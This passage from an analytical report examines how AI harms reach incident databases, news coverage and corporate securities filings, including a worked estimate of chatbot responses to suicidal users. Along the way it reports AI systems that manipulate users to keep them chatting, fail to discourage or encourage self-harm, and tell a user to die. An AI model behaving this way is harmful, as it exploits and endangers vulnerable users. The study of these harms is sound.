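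Records of a harm must also get outside the organization that holds them. The companion app's logs belong to a company that profits from long sessions, and companies have several other reasons not to disclose harms. People who are losing skills may keep quiet too. Li and colleagues point out that workers and students may hide their unsanctioned use of generative AI, so it could be common but rarely reported. Harm from a biased hiring tool is more likely to become public because a rejected applicant can sue. An employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) said that courts have let claims against software vendors go ahead, including in a case against the human resources company Workday. Even then, Mengesha and colleagues rate litigated bias cases as only moderately likely to enter a database.

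### What reliance on news leaves out

Whether a harm is recorded depends mostly on news coverage. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to pick out the incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in links. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of them submit an article because they happened to read it. A layoff may be widely reported and still not become an entry if contributors see it as business news.

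Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. They note that journalists tend to cover what is surprising or controversial, that contributors submit only a small fraction of the incidents in the news, and that almost all the reports are in English. They also expect the database to miss harms that nobody has yet described or investigated properly. This gap is probably larger for loss of agency than for car crashes.

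Large technology companies developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Some of that share must reflect how many people use their products, rather than bias in the coverage. But a small vendor whose software slowly erodes the skills of staff in 40 clinics is much less likely to attract a reporter than a company like Google or Tesla, whose cars' crashes account for 41 incidents.

The record also depends on the habits of a few contributors. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that cases of this kind are prominent partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how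 much attention it received.

These filters can also hide bias. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The case goes unrecorded for much the same reasons as the doctor's loss of skill, even though discrimination is supposedly the kind of harm that gets recorded. Whether a case reaches a database depends on who suffers, where, and in what language, as well as on the type of harm.

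Reliance on news also limits what anyone can learn from the entries. The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation safety databases, which contain the findings of specialist investigators, but news articles seldom explain why a system failed. The editors tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the companies responsible. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports with that tag were official responses, and none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

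They conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to a harm. For example, Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay wrote racist tweets, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. Incidents in which one company both developed and deployed the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Because there are only 48 such incidents, the difference is suggestive at most.

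Richards and colleagues add that a lack of controversy can also be informative, and they are struck by how little debate followed harms by public bodies, some as serious as wrongful arrests. But people can notice a lack of debate only about cases already in the database.

### Harms that may be over-reported

News coverage can also exaggerate a harm. Li and colleagues suggest that deepfake impersonations may be over-reported because they are sensational and the public understands them fairly well. Deepfakes also drew the strongest public reaction among the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. In one incident, fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The database has 21 reports of how parents, the school, police and legislators responded, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The police had not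 recovered any images, though students and staff reportedly saw them in private group chats. The story may well be accurate, but a rumour about declining diagnostic skill at a local hospital would be unlikely to get as much attention on similar evidence.

The databases' methods can also inflate counts. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and the database had 1,460, although the two probably draw on much the same news. The monitor groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other, so coverage of a lawsuit or a retrospective months later can create a new entry for the same event. It also picks up general articles about trends.

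In their search for self-harm cases, Mengesha and colleagues first found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and the three mentioned earlier remained for 2025. Counting entries would therefore have shown a nearly tenfold rise, although the search identified only two more individual cases in 2025 than in 2024.

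Over-reporting can mean that a database has more entries than there were events, as happened here, or that one harm makes up too large a share of the entries. Deepfakes may well be over-reported in the second sense even though most cases are never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now common enough for population surveys to detect, and that surveys are better suited to tracking them than incident reports. The 95 incidents of political manipulation or interference in Li and colleagues' data, mostly deepfakes, may therefore reflect what journalists like to cover more than how people are most often manipulated.

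### The single-event rule

Some harms would stay out of incident databases even if a reporter wrote about them, because of how the databases define an incident. The AI Incident Database defines it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. AIAAIC's definition requires the event to be "sudden". Both definitions fit gradual harms badly. Li and colleagues point out that researchers can measure a loss of creativity or critical thinking only over months or years.

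Suppose the doctor's hospital tested her before and after, the decline was clear, the software caused it, and a newspaper reported all this. Under a strict reading of AIAAIC's definition, her case would still not qualify for the database, because nothing sudden happened. It might qualify if she then missed a patient's tumour and the patient sued. But the entry would probably describe a misdiagnosis, and a researcher counting cases of lost agency could easily overlook it.

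In practice, the rule is looser than the definitions suggest. The OECD's definition includes "an event, circumstance or series of events", which could cover a gradual harm. Paeth and colleagues, who help run the AI Incident Database, say it accepts harms to society as a whole. One entry concerns reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended claims of election fraud to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues admit it is unclear whether those users were harmed as individuals.

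Another entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the authorities took many of the children into foster care. The editors recorded the scandal as a single entry instead of creating one for each family.

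A cumulative harm can enter the public record, but usually after it has become a public controversy, and then it may count as a single entry. In a simple tally, the Dutch scandal has the same weight as a delivery robot that bumps into a pedestrian. Correcting the counts includes adjusting for the number of people affected in each entry, but it can't recover harms that were never recorded.

### What bias and job loss have that other harms lack

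Several features help bias and job loss reach the public record. Bias has a comparison group, such as the men who applied for the same job, which makes it easier to detect and attribute. It also has a legal claimant with a right to sue and a reason to make the facts public. Job loss has official records, such as the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. It also has a date, which makes it easier to report and to fit into a definition based on events. The companion app's user and the doctor's patients have none of these in any usable form.

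Layoffs are also hard to attribute to AI, so they are a good test of how much these advantages matter. In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox to its layoff notices. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and that none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), and all three had discussed adopting AI tools.

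Employers have been much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41% between the two periods, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. AI's share of announced cuts therefore rose from about 5% to 21%.

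These figures are hard to reconcile with the fact that none of the 160 companies reported an AI-related layoff on the form. If each company had a 1 in 50 chance of having such a layoff and reporting it, the chance that none would is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%, so the true rate of reporting on the form is probably below 2%. The comparison is loose, because the notices cover one state and mostly an earlier period, and a few large employers could account for most of the 142,393 cuts. Still, some under-reporting on the form seems likely.

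Employers can interpret the form's wording in different ways. National Law Review notes that the state did not amend the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clearer guidance.

The announced figures may instead be too high. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the Challenger count reflects what employers say and does not independently measure the cause. It quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour analytics firm Lightcast, who says her firm does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data. One record puts AI's share of layoffs at zero and another at about a fifth, but neither establishes what caused the layoffs.

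Job loss is therefore not much easier to attribute to AI than loss of skill, but people record layoffs whatever the cause. AI cannot have caused more than the 692,510 cuts announced in those eleven months, so the dispute is over its share of a known total. Researchers can also check employers' explanations against other data, for example by comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Nobody has a total for professionals whose unaided skill has declined for any reason, so estimates of how many declines AI caused have no upper limit.

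This advantage applies only to announced job cuts. Job loss can also be subtle, as when an employer stops replacing people who leave. The workforce may shrink just as much, but there is no layoff date, no notice and no dismissed worker who could sue. One bill in New York would require employers to report positions left unfilled because of AI.

Lawmakers are also trying to improve the official records. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a law signed on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027, and Giella reports that the state will publish a summary every quarter. In August, supporters of a broader reporting bill in New York were still asking the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing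 of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). If such laws work, the gap between the records on job loss and those on lost skill will widen, regardless of how common either harm becomes.

Researchers can have some of the same advantages when they study subtler harms. The colonoscopy study used clinicians' detection rates from before they had worked with AI as a comparison. De Freitas and colleagues focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, so they could tie manipulation to a fairly specific time. In both cases, someone had to suspect the harm before there was any record of it.

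## Correcting incident counts for reporting and use

If a database lists 10 cases of a harm one year and 30 the next, the technology may have become more dangerous. It is also possible that three times as many people used it, or that journalists picked up three times as large a share of the cases. The count alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it is the product of three quantities:

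recorded cases = reporting rate × exposure × harm rate

The harm rate is the number of cases per unit of exposure, such as a conversation or a mile driven.

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check news-based incident counts against better data, because companies testing them in California must report collisions and mileage to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Part of the mismatch is probably because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. Still, if news-based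 counts track crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to track less visible harms any better.

Dividing incident counts by exposure can reverse the apparent trend. Mengesha and colleagues found that federal crash reports involving automated driving rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5.

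### The monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a general method for this kind of correction, and say that applying it to one harm takes an hour or two. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm, in countable form) and a timeframe. "Are driverless cars getting more dangerous?" becomes "Per million miles that driverless cars drive on US public roads, how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur each year?" A reader who cares only about deaths can see that they need a different question.

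The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and grades the evidence for each estimate.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative record | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Miles driven, from industry totals and company announcements |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, if experts can agree on a range |
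| 4 | None; the analyst abstains | Any harm for which the range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree |

A corrected incident count is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, one for reporting and one for use. Incident databases mostly provide a lower limit, since the true number of cases cannot be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record.

Declining to draw a conclusion is a legitimate result, and not only for subtle harms. For wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues found a few documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years. State and local police run most searches, but nobody keeps a full count of them, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether the harm rate was rising or falling.

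When the evidence is good enough, the directions of the two trends determine the class:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or unknown, the question can't be classified. The labels don't measure the size of a harm. Driverless cars, for example, are labeled mitigating even though crash reports nearly doubled.

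### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The paper's main example is the self-harm study mentioned earlier, which covers conversations where US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The periods are the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

Incident databases are almost useless here. The OECD's monitor has only the four individual cases mentioned earlier. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries are individual cases, and the rest are safety tests and general articles, including one about OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many cases each entry represented, the total went from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. This apparent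 5,000-fold rise comes almost entirely from two general articles.

No authoritative source has the true number, so the estimate is tier 2 and combines company data with web statistics. Its central figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The calculation has three steps.

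1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% of its users are in the United States, and it received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. That gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. The same method gives about 243 million for December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** Taking 0.15% of those users gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Added up, that is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
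3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model. That gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
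| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 times |
| Bad responses per conversation (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm grew by a factor of 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the harm rate changed by a factor of 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56. The paper's answer of 0.55 is about right, but it prints the division upside down as 3/1.7, which would be about 1.76 and would mean that the rate had risen. A conversation about suicide was a little over half as likely to go badly in 2025 as in 2024, but there were three times as many of these conversations, so bad responses rose by two thirds. This puts the trend in the "mitigating" class.

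Mengesha and colleagues also estimate how certain this classification is. They assume, with 95% confidence, that each harm estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. They then simulate many possible sets of true values and classify 58.6% of them as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

With the same inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The method subtracts 14 from 82 and classifies only the resulting 68%, which it splits between mitigating and escalating in the ratio 82 to 14. It labels everything else unclassifiable. The 58.6% score is therefore deliberately cautious and lower than the model's probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, which is closer to 82%. That probability is only as reliable as the two uncertainty factors, which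 are rough guesses.

### The assumptions behind the result

This calculation multiplies exposure by the assumed share of bad responses to get harm, so errors in the number of conversations affect the totals much more than they affect the harm rate. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by monthly chatbot use. The trend depends almost entirely on whether those three percentages are right.

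The test error rates are probably higher than the rates in ordinary conversations. OpenAI chose its test cases because they were likely to draw bad responses, and warns that error rates in the tests "are not representative of average production traffic". If the real rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 and 400,000 bad responses instead of millions, but the harm rate would still have fallen by the same factor. Comparing two periods removes this kind of error if it inflates both rates by the same proportion.

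The evidence that OpenAI's models got better at handling self-harm between August and October 2025 is decent, but all of it comes from the company. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards on self-harm became 65% less common in real use. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the failure rate fell from 19.5% to 11% on a test about self-harm instructions and from 12.6% to 6.7% on a test about self-harm intent.

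The assumed drop from 60% to 20% in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, is much less well supported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave each model 120 prompts, and GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52 (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*). Clinicians working with OpenAI found that even the October version of GPT-5 gave only 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on hard cases, while a drop from 60% to 8% would be a cut of 87%.

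If nothing improved until October and the bad share then fell by 52%, to about 29%, the harm rate for 2025 would be about 49% and the number of bad responses about 6 million. The rate would still be lower than in 2024, but the other errors could be larger than the difference.

The definition of the risk event matters at least as much. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 real messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and did neither in about 44%. They actively encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, which is less than a quarter of the failure rate. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but a gap this large is a reason not to report "4 million bad responses" as "4 million people whom chatbots encouraged to harm themselves".

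Several other assumptions affect the estimate:

- **Every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT.** Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models and found that harmful replies to suicidal messages ranged from 0.35% for gpt-5-nano to 6.40% for grok-4-fast. The differences persist in newer models. With simulated vulnerable users, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports rates of serious harm of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. ChatGPT's share of use fell over the two years, so this assumption does more work in 2025 than in 2024.
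- **The 0.15% applies to every platform and every week.** It is one company's estimate from October 2025. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over the period, 4 million is too high for 2024 and exposure grew even faster than the table shows.
- **OpenAI's detection is accurate enough.** OpenAI notes that when an event is rare, even a good detector may flag more false cases than real ones.
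- **Each user counts once a week.** Some people have several such conversations in a week, and others have one that runs over several weeks.

The exposure figure also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If the 0.15% rate still held, that would be about 1.35 million people worldwide each week.

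### Questions for manipulation and loss of agency

For manipulation, a workable question is: "Each calendar year, among conversations in which a US adult says goodbye to a companion app, in how many does the app use an emotional tactic to keep the user talking?" De Freitas and colleagues provide two of the numbers, though from different apps: users said farewell in 11.5% of conversations, and 37.4% of farewells got a manipulative reply. If both rates held for companion apps in general, every million conversations would include about 115,000 farewells and 43,000 manipulative replies.

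Exposure is unknown because there is no public total for these conversations. User numbers are a poor substitute. Mengesha and colleagues cite 28 million monthly users for Character AI, a large companion platform, in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, but these figures don't measure how many conversations each user had. Even with a total, we couldn't identify a trend until someone repeated the farewell test in a later year.

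OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for suicidal planning. This estimate describes the state of users, and doesn't show that any reply exploited their attachment or that they now make fewer decisions alone. At most, it could define the group for a narrower question about how often a chatbot urges attached users to stay.

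For loss of agency, an analyst could ask how many US doctors who have used AI in colonoscopies for at least six months now find tumours at a lower rate without the software than they did before they had it, per calendar year. Exposure is easier to estimate than harm, since the analyst could use sales records or a survey of hospitals. The colonoscopy study doesn't give the number of doctors harmed. Its 6% is an average across clinicians, which could mean that all of them got slightly worse or that a few got much worse.

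Counting the doctors whose unaided performance declined would require a baseline and many unaided examinations for each of them. A doctor who usually finds something in 25 of 100 patients could, by chance alone, find something in anywhere from 17 to 33 of the next 100, so detecting a modest decline would take far more cases. A hospital that uses the software on every patient produces no unaided results.

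### Where the method fails

The method doesn't work for deliberate attacks because attackers don't announce their attempts, and targets rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the data they used, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breach records didn't include the firm's size, so it was unclear whether breaches at large firms had risen or fallen.

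Harm rates are also hard to calculate for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Counting everyone online as exposed would give a denominator of about 249 million US adults, but that number hardly changes, so any increase in complaints would look like a rise in the harm rate. A covert campaign to manipulate voters through chatbots would pose the same problem.

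A substitute for exposure can also measure the wrong thing. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight software projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. As they acknowledge, their result therefore describes reporting relative to the availability of tools. It doesn't measure how many fakes anyone made or saw.

The method also misses reversals within a period, such as the one in the self-harm case. The monthly inputs imply about 650,000 bad responses in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. The annual totals show only an increase from 2.4 million to 4 million. If the inputs are right, someone who used those totals to argue for new safeguards at the end of 2025 would have been describing a problem that had shrunk by four fifths since July.

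Comparing years also cannot remove a reporting bias that changes over time. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide drew a lot of press attention, so journalists probably reported a larger share of cases in 2025 than in 2024. Other harms, such as strategic instability, may have no countable event to use as the risk event.

### When to use surveys or platform data instead

Surveys work better than incident reports for some harms, such as sexual deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues likewise recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are too diffuse or private for people to report. The right replacement for incident reports depends on who can notice the harm.

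Surveys work when the person affected can recognise what happened. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked 202 people, most of whom had used AI for emotional support in the past year, whether a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or professionals, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Such questions can uncover cases that no journalist would hear about. But 94.6% of the participants had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, so their answers can't be scaled up to all users. A national estimate would require asking a random sample the same questions.

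Researchers need the conversations themselves, or at least a company's counts from them, to measure influence that users don't notice. Measuring lost skill requires testing people without the software, because surveys and chat logs aren't enough. Company counts also have to stay comparable from year to year. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable because its methods are still changing, so a later figure above or below 0.15% could reflect either a new detector or a change in its users.

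## What companies know and what they disclose

The company behind a companion app can answer questions that outside researchers can only approach through tests and estimates. It has logs of every goodbye, so it can count how often the chatbot pleads with users to stay and see how long each user stays afterwards. Many software companies also compare versions of a product by showing them to different users. If a companion app company gave half its users a pleading farewell and the rest a plain one, it would learn how the pleading affects people in everyday use. The company also receives complaints, including those from parents who have read their child's chats. The public sees only what the company publishes or what comes out through a court, a regulator or a leak.

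*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" and that the documents behind the report gave a selective view. Not all such advertisements involve AI, but Meta had tried to measure a harm on its own platforms, and the public learned the result from Reuters.

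Companies don't have evidence on every possible harm. If a hospital never tested how well its doctors found tumours without AI, neither the hospital nor the software vendor has undisclosed data that would show a decline in that skill.

### What disclosure costs a company

Publishing evidence of harm exposes a company to lawsuits, fines and bad press. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet the norm.

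US securities law can add a more specific deterrent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, where a company simply says nothing, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company that says something "could" happen when it already has may be misleading its investors. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle an SEC charge that it had presented the misuse of user data as only a possibility after it had happened.

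Suppose that lawyers at the companion-app company know from the logs that pleading replies have harmed some vulnerable users. They may well see silence as the safest option. If they leave the subject out of the company's filings, investors probably can't sue over the omission. If they write that such replies could harm users, the statement may be misleading because the harm has already happened. If they write that it has happened, they give future plaintiffs evidence.

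### Comparing incidents with securities filings

Companies registered with the SEC still have to describe their financially material AI risks, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of large US companies in the S&P 500 naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

To find out which harms these filings cover, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the 24 MIT risk types, and the models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. For each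 incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that risk type before the harm began, and whether it did so in its next filing.

Only 1,901 incidents had filings on both sides. Most of the others dropped out because they involved no company registered with the SEC.

Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had mentioned "risks related to harmful content" in its January 2024 annual report, so this incident counts as disclosed in advance. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet named no matching risk type before or after, so this incident counts as never disclosed.

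Of the 1,901 matched incidents, half (950) involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. The company disclosed the risk type both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99 and only before in 7. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Companies that had already disclosed the risk type usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

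| Kind of harm | Share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, including false output and attacks on the system | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Unfair discrimination | 55–64% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 55–64% |
| Concentration of power | 95% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 97% |
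| Damage to the information ecosystem | 100% |

Allmendinger and colleagues treat the last three rows as harms to society. Companies disclosed the risk type in 4 of those 169 incidents, about 2%, compared with 67% for system failures. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its harms to society. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society came out as disclosed in advance, compared with the actual 1%.

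The percentages depend on what counts as a match. One general sentence in a filing is enough to count an incident as disclosed. In a sample of 94 incidents counted as disclosed, one of the AI coders judged that only 46 had a passage describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. On a stricter standard, companies disclosed well under half of the incidents.

A coarser standard, matching by the seven broad MIT domains, lowers the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem, which seems too generous. Still, the 2% disclosure figure holds only for fairly specific categories.

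### Manipulation, overreliance and lost agency in the filings

The 42% figure for fraud and manipulation is weak evidence about products that manipulate their own users, because in most of these incidents a third party or a user misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The figure also comes from a small part of the record, probably fewer than 100 incidents. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because reports often don't identify the company whose AI the scammers used.

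The disclosure figure for overreliance is in the same range as the figure for discrimination, but much of the overreliance disclosure concerns cars. Tesla has disclosed this type of risk since February 2016 because drivers may trust its driver-assistance features too much. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely do not disclose the same type of risk from their chatbots. The figure is therefore poor evidence that investors or others can learn about emotional dependence from filings.

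Snap named no AI harms in its annual report of February 2023. In August its chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image to users on its own, and in October Snap added a warning to its filings that its AI products might "produce outputs that are harmful, misleading, inaccurate, or biased". Snap said this could damage its reputation and user engagement, but did not mention users becoming attached to the chatbot in the new passage.

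Financial materiality may be an especially poor test for whether companies should disclose user dependence. Wrong answers can drive users away and cost the company money, but dependent users keep coming back, so their dependence may seem to benefit the company until somebody sues.

Of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, only 38 involved loss of agency or overreliance. For 35 of those 38, the relevant passages describe harm only to the company, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. The same was true of 85 of the 530 incidents in five of the other six MIT domains combined. Under the usual pattern, a maker of tumour-detection software would warn investors about lawsuits over misuse but not mention harm to patients.

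The sorting rules also make loss of agency hard to find. Each incident gets one risk type, based on harm that has already occurred. If the doctor who had stopped looking carefully missed a tumour, the case would probably be classified as overreliance, whether or not her skills had declined lastingly.

### Why discrimination entered the filings and harms to society did not

Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the risk type in 85% of the incidents where AI demeaned or mistreated a group of people without causing economic harm, a category that combines discrimination with toxic content. Since then, the figure has been 3%. For harms to society, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

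Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the people harmed can make the company pay. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the product, and so can people whose privacy is violated. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. When a search engine weakens a country's independent press, the harm falls on the public at large and few people have a claim of their own, so the company may never bear the cost.

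That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the timing. Discrimination was illegal long before 2023, and Microsoft warned investors about biased data as early as August 2018. At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of companies disclosed the risk. Disclosure rose across many risk types after ChatGPT's release.

The researchers found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% of the 972 came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Most companies seem to have started naming these risks because so many others were writing about AI, and seldom because of a recent incident of their own.

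Liability may instead explain which risks companies disclose. In one sentence, Alphabet lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property, defamation, privacy and cybersecurity. Most of these could lead to lawsuits. The fall from 85% to 3% therefore shows that companies now mention discrimination, but it is weak evidence that they describe it well or do anything about it.

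Fraud is an exception, because its victims are identifiable and lose money, yet companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of cases. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. An identifiable victim is apparently not enough to prompt disclosure if the victim can't recover anything from the company.

The researchers knew what companies disclosed but had no data on what the incidents cost those companies. When a harm is missing from the disclosures, they can't tell whether it cost the company nothing or the company failed to disclose the cost.

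### What companies acknowledge elsewhere

Companies also write about AI in many places outside their securities filings. Saeri and colleagues, several of whom also ran the expert survey on AI risks, examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. The companies are the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The documents, mostly collected in early 2026, include annual reports, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. They count a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognises anywhere in these documents that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it describes no response.

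The table compares the results with the experts' estimates of how likely each risk is to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new measures.

| Risk type | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it | The 13 of them that develop general-purpose AI | Experts' likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 29% | 46% | 36% |
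| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 23% | 35% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 8% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |

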